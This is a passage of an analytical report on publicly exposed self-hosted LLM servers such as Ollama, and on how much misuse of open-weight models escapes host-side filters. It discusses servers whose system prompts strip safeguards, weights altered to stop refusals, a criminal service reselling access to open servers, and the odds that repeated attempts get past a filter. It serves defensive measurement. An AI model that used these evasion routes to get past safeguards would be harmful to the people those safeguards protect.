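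Some open servers are also honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 open servers on a single day in September 2025, then excluded those that offered more than 45 different services, which were probably honeypots. Censys sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600 or so, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

| Scan | Period | Servers or addresses found |
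|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 in total |
| Xu and colleagues | One year to February 2026 | 152,137 in total; 13,254 on an average day |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100; about 10,600 without likely decoys; about 1,500 answered a question |

All these scans miss computers that aren't open to the internet, which are almost certainly the large majority of those running these models. Ollama's *qwen2:7b* page shows 4.8 million downloads for Qwen2, an older Alibaba model. Even if nine in ten were repeats, the other 480,000 downloads of this one model would be nearly three times the number of servers in the SentinelLABS scan.

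The scans also record which servers respond, not how much each is used, so a server processing thousands of prompts an hour counts the same as an idle one. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) add in *OllamaDrama* that Ollama can pass requests to models in the cloud, so some apparently self-hosted use takes place on a provider's machines.

SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with system prompts that removed the model's safeguards, but most system prompts were hidden from the researchers. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), they could read the prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. Checking system prompts also misses models whose weights someone has altered to stop them refusing, since these need no special instructions. And people who use a model for crime have good reason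 to keep strangers off their servers, so the scan may miss the most serious misuse.

### What a cloud company can do about them

SentinelLABS classified the servers' locations in two ways. In one, the largest cloud companies had 32% of the servers, and telecom or residential networks had another 32%. In the other, 56% were on fixed-access networks, which include home internet providers. SentinelLABS considers both classifications accurate and says they differ because networks are hard to sort into types. Between 16% and 19% of the labels were missing, depending on the classification.

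Home servers probably account for a smaller share of use than of servers. Those on telecom and residential networks stored more models on average, but were less often running one when scanned. Servers rented from smaller cloud companies stayed online more consistently.

The location matters because a cloud company owns the machine and has a contract with the person renting it. It can block outside connections to Ollama, revoke the customer's credentials or switch the machine off. A household's internet provider controls only the connection. It could write to the customer or perhaps block some incoming traffic, but it can't stop a program running on the customer's computer.

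Xu and colleagues found that about 775 new addresses appeared each day and 761 disappeared, so a single round of warnings from cloud companies would soon be out of date. Continuous checks or safer default settings would work better, but they would only keep strangers out. The owner could still use any model, with or without safeguards.

### Old labels on newer models

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families in the SentinelLABS scan, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, servers or days. Alibaba and Google had released Qwen3 and Gemma 3 by then, so the ranking could suggest that people who host their own models stick with old ones and would ignore a corrected version.

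However, the labels are a poor guide to a model's age. The "family" that an Ollama server reports for each model mostly reflects the model's architecture, which developers often keep from one release to the next. Ollama labels both Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 "qwen2". Attogram (2025), a personal page of test results, lists the same label for Qwen2.5-Coder and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It lists "llama" for Llama 3.2, for Mistral 7B, which comes from a different company, and for a model altered to remove its refusals.

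"Gemma2" looks like better evidence of an old model, because Attogram lists Gemma 3 under a separate label. But an example in Ollama's *List models* documentation labels a Gemma 3 model "gemma", so the labelling isn't entirely consistent. Xu and colleagues' scan also differs from SentinelLABS's. It covers much of the same period, but Gemma 3 is its third most common family and Gemma2 isn't in its top ten. SentinelLABS may have grouped Google's models differently.

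The names of individual models suggest that old models remain common on open servers, which the family ranking can't show. Versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, all released in 2024, hold four of the top ten places in Xu and colleagues' list. The most common single model was smollm2:135m, with 135 million parameters. A model that small can't do much, which is another reason not to treat a count of servers as a measure of serious use.

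Most of the models on these servers would be easy to run at home. In the Censys count, 87% of running models took up less than 10 GB. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the quantised formats it observed used 4 bits per weight, and that one format, Q4_K_M, was on 48% of servers. It warns that a flaw in how such a popular format handles certain text could affect a large part of these servers at once. This uniformity could also help a defender, since a corrected copy in Q4_K_M would suit nearly half of the servers.

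### Why people host models themselves

Elzer and colleagues attribute the growth of self-hosting to a desire for lower costs, more privacy and more control, none of which implies harmful intent.

A case study from Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, illustrates all three. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one of the company's developers for eight weeks. The developer spent the first four weeks using Anthropic's coding agent with Claude Opus models over an API, and the next four using an open-source agent with the open-weight models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on the company's own Nvidia hardware.

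Self-hosting kept the company's source code on its internal network, which made it easier to comply with data protection rules. It also freed the developer from the vendor's request limits. Self-hosting cut the total cost, including the developer's time, by 40.1% if other teams shared the hardware, but raised it by 43.8% if the company reserved the hardware for this work alone. Claude was cheaper than its list price suggests because Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed, and 99.3% of the prompt tokens qualified for that lower price.

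The work went less smoothly with the self-hosted models, where repairs made up 74.9% of code changes, compared with 45.9% with Claude. The study can't show what caused the difference, because it covered only one developer and the model and agent changed at the same time. It also doesn't test buying access to GLM from an inference provider, which would have avoided the cost of the hardware but sent the code outside the company.

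Self-hosting may well be growing. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that more than 294,000 addresses exposed one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. This counts only exposed servers, but private use probably isn't shrinking.

A company like Pegatron can escape a host's filter without doing anything wrong. It can run its own guard model if it needs one, and it would probably want a corrected version of GLM. An estimate therefore has to state whether it covers all use, misuse, or users who want protection, because the shares can be very different.

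### A formula for the escaping share

People reach a model by several routes, such as a hosted service or their own computer. For any defensive measure, the share of use that escapes it is:

escaping share = 1 − the sum over all routes of (share of use × share of operators acting × effectiveness)

The operator is whoever decides whether to apply the measure, which is the provider on a hosted service and the user on a self-hosted model. The share of operators who apply it must be weighted by how much use each one handles. Effectiveness is the proportion of attacks the measure stops where an operator has applied it.

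Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a model's use is hosted, that hosts with 70% of this traffic filter it, and that their filters stop 90% of attacks. The filters then stop 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 38%, of all attacks, and 62% escape. Self-hosting accounts for 40 of those 62 percentage points, hosts without filters for 18, and attacks that the filters miss for 4. Perfect filters would therefore only reduce the share that escapes to 58%, unless more hosts adopted them.

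This calculation assumes that misuse follows the same routes as other use, but the hosted share of misuse is probably lower. If that share were 30% instead of 60%, 81% of misuse would escape.

### When misusers move

The example also assumes that nobody reacts to the filters. If half of the misusers who face a filter move to an unfiltered host or their own computer, 81% of misuse escapes. If only 30% of misuse was on hosted services to begin with, and half of the filtered misusers also move, 91% escapes.

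No study has measured how many people would move. The estimate that one in seven of Civitai's banned models reappeared on Hugging Face counts models, not their users. A router's customers can switch hosts easily.

People without suitable hardware can also use somebody else's. The Hacker News reports that Pillar Security traced a criminal service that searches the internet for open Ollama servers and similar systems, tests the quality of their answers and resells access at a discount. Its customers need neither a powerful computer nor an account with a legitimate host. Elzer and colleagues set up four decoy Ollama servers in the summer of 2026, which received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in 84 days. Most of the requests were automated searches for servers and models, but some were attempts to exploit the servers or manipulate the model. When a cloud company closes an open server to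 outsiders, it protects the server's owner and also leaves misusers with one fewer server to use.

How many misusers move to avoid a filter depends on how many hosts filter. Suppose 95% of a very large model's misuse is on hosted services, and filters miss 10% of the misuse they screen. If hosts with 70% of the traffic filter and half of the misusers who face a filter move, 70% of misuse escapes. If every host filters, misusers can move only by finding hardware big enough to run the model. If only 10% manage that, 23% of misuse escapes.

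Most of this improvement comes from leaving people without an easy alternative. If half of them could still move, universal filtering would reduce the escaping share only to 57%. The last few hosts to adopt a filter can therefore have an effect far out of proportion to their traffic, and a single popular host that sells an uncensored version could undo much of the gain. Universal filtering would achieve far less for a small model that runs on a laptop, because people can always run it on their own computers.

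Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts against a filter that stops 90% of requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If 60% of use is hosted and 70% of hosted traffic is filtered, as originally assumed, about 95% of people who make 20 attempts would get what they want, even if none of them changed host.

### When users want the protection

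A corrected version that protects users from an attack doesn't drive them away, so the calculation doesn't have to account for users leaving. It must still separate people who get their files from a hub, where they might hear about a correction, from those who get them elsewhere.

| Route | Share of use | Share adopting the update | Effectiveness | Share of all use protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
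| Hosted | 60% | 90% | 90% | 48.6% |
| Self-hosted, files from a hub | 30% | 30% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Self-hosted, files from elsewhere | 10% | 0% | – | 0% |

In this example, 43% of use stays unprotected. The 30% adoption rate among self-hosting users may be optimistic, given how few owners of open Ollama servers updated them. But even at 3% adoption, the unprotected share would rise only to 51%, because most of the protection comes from hosts.

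Adoption by self-hosting users matters much more for a small model. Suppose that only 20% of its use is hosted and 70% is self-hosted with files from a hub. If 30% of the self-hosting users adopt the update, 65% of use stays unprotected. If 3% adopt it, 82% stays unprotected. If Ollama and similar programs warned their users and 80% updated, the unprotected share would be 33%. A hub that wants to protect the users of small models should therefore put most of its effort into getting updates onto people's own machines, even if persuading a few large hosts is easier.

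### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption in the filtering example at a time. The range for hosted use comes from the two earlier examples of how much self-hosted use there might be, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Share that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted share of use | 60% | 25% to 91% | 84% to 43% |
| Share of hosted traffic that hosts filter | 70% | 20% to 95% | 89% to 49% |
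| Share of attacks that filters stop | 90% | 50% to 99% | 79% to 58% |
| Share of misusers who move when they face a filter | 0% | 90% to 0% | 96% to 62% |

The first three numbers are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the share that filters stop. But they differ in how uncertain they are and how much they can be improved. The hosted share and the share of traffic that hosts filter each change the result by about 40 points, while the quality of the filter changes it by about 20. A filter that already stops 90% can't improve much. For most models, getting more hosts to use a reasonable filter would do more good than perfecting existing filters.

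The estimated share of use that escapes ranges from 14%, if the first three assumptions all take their highest values, to 98%, if they all take their lowest. This range is too wide to support a general claim about how well hubs and hosts can defend open-weight models. If misusers moved elsewhere, the share of misuse that escapes would be more likely to fall in the upper part of the range.

Better measurements could narrow the estimate considerably. Request counts from inference providers would supply the hosted half of the first assumption. Researchers could estimate the self-hosted half by surveying a random sample of companies and developers about where they run each model and how heavily they use it. Programs such as Ollama could also ask users for permission to count their requests without recording the text. Users who agreed wouldn't be typical, and people with something to hide would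 decline, but even a rough count would improve on counting open servers.

Repeated audits of the main hosts, with results weighted by each host's traffic, would show how much hosted use passes through a filter. The audits should give testers several attempts, let them adapt, and report both how many testers succeed and how many requests get through. Hugging Face's logs could show what share of the people who download from it adopt updates.

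Movement is the hardest to measure. A router could count how many customers send a blocked request to another provider within, say, an hour. A provider could also introduce a new filter for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compare how many in each half stop sending requests that match the attack. The difference would include people who gave up as well as people who moved, so it would set an upper limit on how many moved because of the filter. The router's count would set a lower limit, because it would miss anyone who switches to running a model at home.
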